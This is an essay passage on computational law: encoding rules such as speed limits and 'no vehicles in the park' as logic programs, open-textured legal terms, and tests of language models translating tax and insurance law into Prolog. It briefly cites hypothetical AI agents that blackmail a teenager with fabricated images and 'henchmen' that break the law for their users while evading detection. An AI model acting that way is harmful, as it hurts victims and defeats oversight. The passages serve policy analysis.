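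The experiment is good evidence against leaving enforcement software to developers, but weaker evidence about a car that checks its own speed. Such a car doesn't need to know how many offences ten minutes of speeding would count as, because it can avoid speeding altogether. Its developer would still have to decide whether the car may briefly exceed the limit, for example to keep up with traffic, and different developers might well decide differently.

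### Automatic reporting and personal speed limits

Genesereth's friendly cop only gives advice. In his post for Stanford Law School, he also imagines a punitive version, in which the car's computer immediately reports each violation to the Department of Motor Vehicles. Insurers already offer devices that track driving, and charge careful drivers less. Genesereth suggests that a dashboard could show the driver's unpaid fines and insurance premium next to the speed and the limit. He wonders whether people would slow down as they saw the amounts rise. Under the strictest way of counting offences, the driver in the example above would see a new fine every second.

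He also suggests that technology could make new kinds of rule possible. Speed limits already vary by place, time of day and whether the vehicle is a truck. Genesereth asks whether a Ferrari should have a higher limit than a Cadillac because it is safer at high speed, and whether limits could depend on the driver's age, eyesight or blood pressure. As a precedent, he points out that US aviation authorities bar people with poor eyesight from piloting commercial flights. A roadside sign could not display a different limit for every driver, so a computer in the car would have to work it out.

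Genesereth expects these changes to make roads safer and enforcement more efficient and less random. He expects less random enforcement to reduce the frustration people feel when they pay a penalty and others go free. He worries that automatic reporting may violate privacy and that discriminating by personal characteristics may be unfair. A limit based on blood pressure would raise both problems, because the car would need the driver's medical data. He leaves open whether any of this is a good idea, and asks how people could bring it about if it is, or prevent it if it isn't.

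Chaudhri and colleagues warn that automated compliance could create new forms of surveillance. They recommend zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for proving a statement true without revealing the data behind it. A bank could prove that a payment met the rules without disclosing the amount or the recipient, and a car might prove that it had kept to the limit without reporting where it had been. Such proofs would help only with precise rules, and they would not address the unfairness of personal limits.

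Consistent enforcement also has a drawback. Genesereth gives the example of a man driving his pregnant wife to hospital, and says that people might be willing to overlook a minor infraction like his. A police officer can let it go, but a computer that reports every violation can't unless somebody has encoded the exception. Genesereth accepts that there may be too many exceptions to list.

Legal scholars call this the problem of perfect enforcement. It was a major theme at a 2025 workshop in Cambridge on law-following AI, a proposal to design AI agents that refuse to act illegally. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, note that people often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they approve of, such as traffic laws. Perfect enforcement can also change what a law does. For example, regulators enforce Europe's data protection law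 selectively, and comprehensive automated monitoring could lead to stricter enforcement of rarely used provisions than legislators intended.

O'Keefe and colleagues conclude that AI agents should probably not obey many laws perfectly. This complicates building a compliance check, because a machine-readable rule has to include the amount of tolerance, and legislatures rarely specify it. It would be odd for a statute to set a limit of 50 km/h and then allow 53. A regulator could publish a tolerance separately, but many drivers would then treat the higher figure as the real limit.

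Robohub reports that Hartzog considered perfect prevention even worse than perfect enforcement. A driver who gets an automatic ticket for speeding to a hospital still gets there quickly and can ask a court to cancel the fine. If the car prevents speeding, the driver arrives late and has no ticket to contest. Courts would also hear fewer of the cases through which they correct bad rules, a process Genesereth compares to debugging.

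## Open-textured language and the case for language models

A numerical speed limit is fairly easy to encode, but many legal terms are not. A term has open texture when it is unsettled whether it applies to some cases. Genesereth illustrates this with a town regulation, "No vehicles in the park", an example that legal philosophers have argued about since H. L. A. Hart used it in the 1950s. A family car is plainly a vehicle, but Genesereth asks whether the word also covers a bicycle, a skateboard, roller skates, a baby stroller or a horse. It is also unclear how high the park extends, so a helicopter hovering at 10 feet might break the rule while one flying over at 100 feet might not.

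In the notation of the office example, the regulation is short:

```
illegal  if  vehicle(X) and in_park(X)
```

An interpreter can apply this rule once it has the facts. But somebody has to decide whether to list a skateboard as a vehicle, and the rule provides no guidance on that. If nobody lists it, the program finds no violation, just as it would if a court had ruled that skateboards are allowed.

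Drafters could define "vehicle" precisely, but Genesereth explains why they often don't. Technology changes after they write the rule, as when someone puts a motor on a skateboard. Politicians sometimes leave a term vague on purpose because they can agree on the word but not on what it covers, and the courts have to settle it later. Even a precise rule has exceptions, such as the drive to hospital. Nobody can foresee all of them, and Genesereth adds that listing the foreseeable ones would make the law very complicated. Unforeseen cases seem the better reason, since he also believes that computers keep complexity from being harmful.

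In his 2015 talk, Genesereth places computational law close to legal formalism, which treats the written law as definitive. On this view, lawmakers have already weighed the competing interests, so the people who apply the law need not weigh them again. He contrasts this with legal realism, which he describes as letting judges balance the parties' interests case by case. Many realists would reply that they were describing what judges do anyway. He concludes that his method suits civil law countries, where courts take statutes more or less literally, better than common law countries such as the United States, where judges also develop the law. This somewhat overstates the difference between the two systems, since civil codes also contain broad terms such as "good faith".

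He also concedes that deduction is only part of legal reasoning. Judges often reason from earlier cases. To decide whether the ban covers an electric scooter, a court might ask whether the scooter is more like a bicycle or a motorcycle, and what the ban is meant to prevent. In 2015 Genesereth said that computational law "simply cannot be applied" where a case needs this kind of analogy. By 2021 he was curious about formalising analogy, but he thought the technology was not yet adequate.

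### Working around vague terms

One of Genesereth's answers is to let users decide whether a vague term applies when they enter the facts. For example, the user tells the program whether the thing in the park is a vehicle. This works reasonably well for a program that gives advice, although a skateboarder who wants to use the park has a reason to answer no.

Applying open-textured terms is much harder when no person is present. Suppose a delivery robot could take a short cut through the park. Its designer could ask a lawyer beforehand whether the robot is a vehicle, since that needs answering only once. But nobody can decide beforehand whether each of its manoeuvres will be "dangerous", because that depends on who is nearby at the time. The robot could call a remote assistant, as Waymo's car did at the school bus in Austin, but that takes time and the assistant may be wrong. Or it could refuse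 to act whenever a term is unsettled, but then it might complete few deliveries. Genesereth doesn't discuss these options, presumably because nearly all his examples have a user.

He also suggests avoiding areas of law that are full of vague terms. He lists building codes, export restrictions, workplace safety, company travel policies and privacy among the more promising areas. Including privacy seems optimistic, given that Europe's data protection law relies on terms such as "legitimate interests". A company that sells legal advice software can leave out an area of law, but the owner of a self-driving car can't, because the rules on careless driving apply to the car along with the speed limit.

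Genesereth points out that judges may have decided so many cases about a vague term that the statute and the rulings together amount to categorical rules, which a program can apply. This is true of old terms in busy areas of law, but least likely to be true when the law is applied to a new kind of machine, which is where he expects the trouble to arise. Somebody also still has to encode the rulings and keep them up to date.

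Finally, Genesereth argues that an imperfect tool can still be useful. Newtonian mechanics is wrong, he says, but people rely on it in 99.99% of their daily lives and have specialised techniques for the rest. He uses the percentage as an illustration and has not measured how many legal questions a program can answer. That share must vary a great deal between areas of law.

The analogy also overlooks that physicists know where Newton's theory fails, such as at speeds near that of light, and can calculate the error. A logic program gives no comparable warning and derives its answer about a skateboard in the same way as its answer about a lorry. Genesereth relies on the courts to deal with the failures. That is reasonable for software that informs citizens, who can ignore bad advice or ask a lawyer. But when a machine acts on the answer, the court may hear the case only after somebody has been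 hurt.

### Reading the law as written

Cullen O'Keefe and his co-authors think there is no longer much reason to work around vague terms. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), they set out the proposal that the Cambridge workshop discussed. Under this proposal, an agent would refuse illegal orders even from the people it works for and would read the law largely in natural language, as a person does.

They observe that earlier scholars assumed software could not interpret open-textured language, and so mostly imagined programmers translating a few specific laws into code. Current models can interpret such language, read a statute that has not been translated into code, search for recent amendments and court decisions, and consult a lawyer in a hard case.

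This is a strong objection to Genesereth's approach. A language model can attempt analogies that he says deduction cannot make, such as comparing the scooter with the bicycle, and it can consider whether a repair truck falls outside the purpose of the ban. It can do this at the moment of action, when no person is there to judge. It also handles unforeseen cases, which a programmer cannot encode in advance.

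The breadth of the law matters even more for agents that work on computers than for cars, which mainly need traffic law. *Law-Following AI* describes an imaginary agent that joins an online group of cryptocurrency investors, learns that a teenager has made a large profit, and blackmails him with fabricated images. Such an agent could break laws on extortion, privacy, fraud and much else, and nobody is likely to encode all of those laws in advance. O'Keefe and his co-authors therefore want agents to have legal duties about as broad as those of humans, though they accept that an agent should sometimes take a legal risk. They think the case for these duties is strongest where agents exercise government power.

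O'Keefe and his co-authors gave mixed evidence of models' legal ability. On LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tests, GPT-4 applied rules to facts correctly 82.2% of the time, but models recalled the rules correctly only 59.2% of the time. They acknowledged this and based their argument on how quickly models were improving. Models have improved a lot since GPT-4 was released in 2023, so relying on further improvement looks reasonable.

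However, an agent that understands the law will not necessarily obey it. The same article warns of "AI henchmen", agents that serve their users loyally and break the law whenever doing so is advantageous. A henchman might use its understanding of the law to avoid getting caught.

### What explicit rules still offer

Advocates of formal encoding can reply that a logic program's conclusions are repeatable and open to inspection. A language model can also write out its reasoning, but *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2026) notes that this reasoning is less dependably connected to the model's answer than a logic program's derivation is to its conclusion, and that it can badly mislead a reader. If an auditor finds a mistake in an encoded rule, the correction applies to every later case that uses the rule.

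A separate program can also check an agent's actions without relying on the agent's motives. This would be useful against a henchman if the agent could not bypass the check or feed it false facts.

In *Computational Law in the Digital Age*, the legal scholar Jerrold Soh defends the modest scope of the original idea. He points out that Love and Genesereth proposed computational law for settings where people can manage open texture, and that critics often attack a more ambitious plan to make all law computable. He compares an encoded law to a map, which can be useful without reproducing every detail of the ground. He also wants to combine computational law with language models. The models could translate law into logic, which now requires expensive people skilled in both fields, and the logic could then constrain what the models produce. A simple version would check the cases a model cites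 against a list of real ones before the user sees them.

Several people around CodeX are working on this combination. CodeX's *System 2 Legal Reasoning* describes a project, led by Marzieh Nabi, that aims to use language models to turn bodies of law into logic programs. Stanford held a panel on joining the two approaches, *Hybrid Legal Intelligence*, in 2024 and another in April 2026. In its description of the 2026 panel, Stanford Law School warned that good results on standard tests do not necessarily show genuine reasoning. It also asked which formal tools could provide guarantees for induction, analogy and prediction, the kinds of reasoning that Genesereth's method leaves out.

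The panellists included Nabi, Genesereth's textbook co-author Vinay Chaudhri and his Symbium co-founder Abhijeet Mohapatra. Genesereth was not among them, so the description is not evidence of his view. He comments only on the winner of that year's CodeX Prize in the university's report on the conference, *Stanford’s FutureLaw Explores What Comes Next as AI Reshapes the Law* (2026). He does not appear to have said publicly whether the models released since 2021 have changed his mind about language software.

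### Translating law into logic

Computational law would take much less work if a language model could reliably write the logic program. In an early test in January 2024, Wiles asked the GPT-4 of the time to translate four English statements into the kind of logic he also used for his robot guard dog. Three of the four translations ran but encoded the wrong norm.

One statement required a secretary to write down anything a manager was obliged to do. GPT-4 added a test involving a man called Dave, with a comment that his secretary would have no obligation because Dave was not a manager. The code assigned her the obligation anyway, because it never checked who was a manager. A second program was supposed to order people out of a room if they were blond or had no tie, but it ordered everybody out. Three of its four test cases were people who should have left, so the error was easy to miss. The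 third faulty program was supposed to keep satellites 200 kilometres from the International Space Station, but it measured distance along the Earth's surface, so two spacecraft 400 kilometres apart vertically could count as being in the same place.

Wiles noticed none of these errors until he prepared his 2026 paper. He ran a single session with one model that is now obsolete, so the failure rate he found is only of historical interest. The kind of error still matters, because a program that runs and looks right, unlike one that crashes, may go into use before anyone notices the problem.

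Kant, Nabi and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test with insurance in *Towards Robust Legal Reasoning*. They asked seven models whether a simplified hospital policy covered each of nine claims. In all ten trials, five of the models scored 78% and missed the same two claims. One concerned a police officer whose son had bitten him on the ankle while the officer was off duty. The policy excluded injuries that arose from police service, and the models wrongly applied this exclusion to the bite. Since these models repeated the same errors in every trial, repeatability alone is not much of an argument for a logic program either.

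The researchers then asked the models to translate the policy and the claims into Prolog. Six of the seven did worse than when they had answered directly, scoring between 41% and 73%. OpenAI's o1-preview barely changed, from 88% to 89%. DeepSeek-R1's code sometimes required several exclusions to apply at once when any one should have been enough to refuse a claim.

Expert guidance made a large difference. When the researchers told the models which facts a claim would contain and what to call them, three of four models produced encodings that got all nine claims right in each of five attempts. On two harder sections of a Stanford student health plan, both on fertility treatment, o1 scored 95% and 87%, while GPT-4o scored 56% and 37%. Among other errors, GPT-4o left out a rule that women aged 39 or over need a recent hormone test.

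These tests are small, and the comparison makes the guided method look better than it is, because the researchers had already translated the test claims into Prolog. The guidance also contained some of the legal analysis, since whoever chooses the list of facts decides which distinctions matter, much as Genesereth's user decides what counts as a vehicle.

### The tax experiment

Jurayj and his co-authors tested language models on 100 invented tax cases, based on nine sections of the US tax code. They counted an answer as correct only if it matched the true tax to the nearest dollar. They compared three methods. In the first, the model read the law and calculated the tax itself. In the second, it translated both the law and the facts into Prolog, and an interpreter calculated the tax. In the third, people had already encoded the law, and the model translated only the facts, with the five most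 similar solved cases as examples. If a program failed to run properly within ten seconds, the researchers treated the case as unanswered.

They also estimated each method's cost per tax return, counting overpaid tax, a 20% penalty on large underpayments, and $270 (the average American's cost of filing) for each unanswered case.

| Model | Method | Correct | Wrong | Unanswered | Cost per return |
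|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Model alone | 48 | 52 | 0 | $533 |
| GPT-4.1 | Model translates law and facts | 39 | 31 | 30 | $229 |
| GPT-4.1 | People encode law, model translates facts | 87 | 8 | 5 | $248 |
| o3 | Model alone | 56 | 44 | 0 | $6,432 |
| o3 | Model translates law and facts | 75 | 15 | 10 | $47 |
| o3 | People encode law, model translates facts | 81 | 13 | 6 | $60 |
| GPT-5 | Model alone | 76 | 24 | 0 | $299 |
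| GPT-5 | Model translates law and facts | 53 | 13 | 34 | $123 |
| GPT-5 | People encode law, model translates facts | 86 | 9 | 5 | $16 |

GPT-5 alone got three-quarters of the cases right, but its mistakes were expensive enough that sending every taxpayer to a professional would have cost slightly less. That estimate is very uncertain, because a few large errors can change it a lot. With human-encoded law, GPT-5's cost fell to $16. Some of the improvement may come from the solved examples, which the researchers always supplied with the encoded law.

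Machine translation of the law helped o3 but reduced the number of correct answers from GPT-5. Wiles's silent errors also persisted in a milder form. When GPT-5 translated everything, 66 of its programs produced an answer, and 13 of those were wrong. Newer models will probably do better, but somebody would still need to check the encoded law before a machine relied on it.

The study supports Genesereth's method for unambiguous rules, the kind of law it suits best. It doesn't settle the dispute over open texture, because the people who built the test had edited the tax code to remove its ambiguities. Neither the models nor the logic programs were tested on questions like whether a skateboard is a vehicle.

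### Letting a model judge

Soh suggests that machine learning could stand in for an expert on questions such as whether a company made "reasonable efforts" to fix a breach of contract. He intends this as a quick approximation for developers waiting for a lawyer's opinion, not as a replacement for the lawyer. A delivery robot at the park gate may have no lawyer to consult. If the robot used Soh's method, a language model would classify it as a vehicle or not, and a logic program would derive the legal consequences.

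An auditor could then inspect the whole derivation except the one judgment that people were likely to dispute, for which there would be only the model's explanation. The arrangement still has some value, because the log would show which judgment decided the case. If a court later ruled that delivery robots were vehicles, somebody could add that to the rules, and the model would no longer have to judge it.

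The robot could also act only on judgments that passed a second check. Jurayj and colleagues tried this on tax cases, accepting an answer only when two methods agreed. GPT-4.1 calculated the tax directly and also by using the human-encoded law, which produced 47 correct answers, no wrong answers and 53 unanswered cases. The same check on GPT-5 produced 71 correct answers, 5 wrong answers and 24 unanswered cases.

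Agreement between the methods would be less reassuring for a vague term such as "vehicle", since both might misinterpret it in the same way. Disagreement could be more useful, because it might show that the law is unsettled and that a person should decide. An agent drafting a contract can usually wait for that decision, but a car in moving traffic often can't, so its designer has to choose in advance what it will do until the question is settled.
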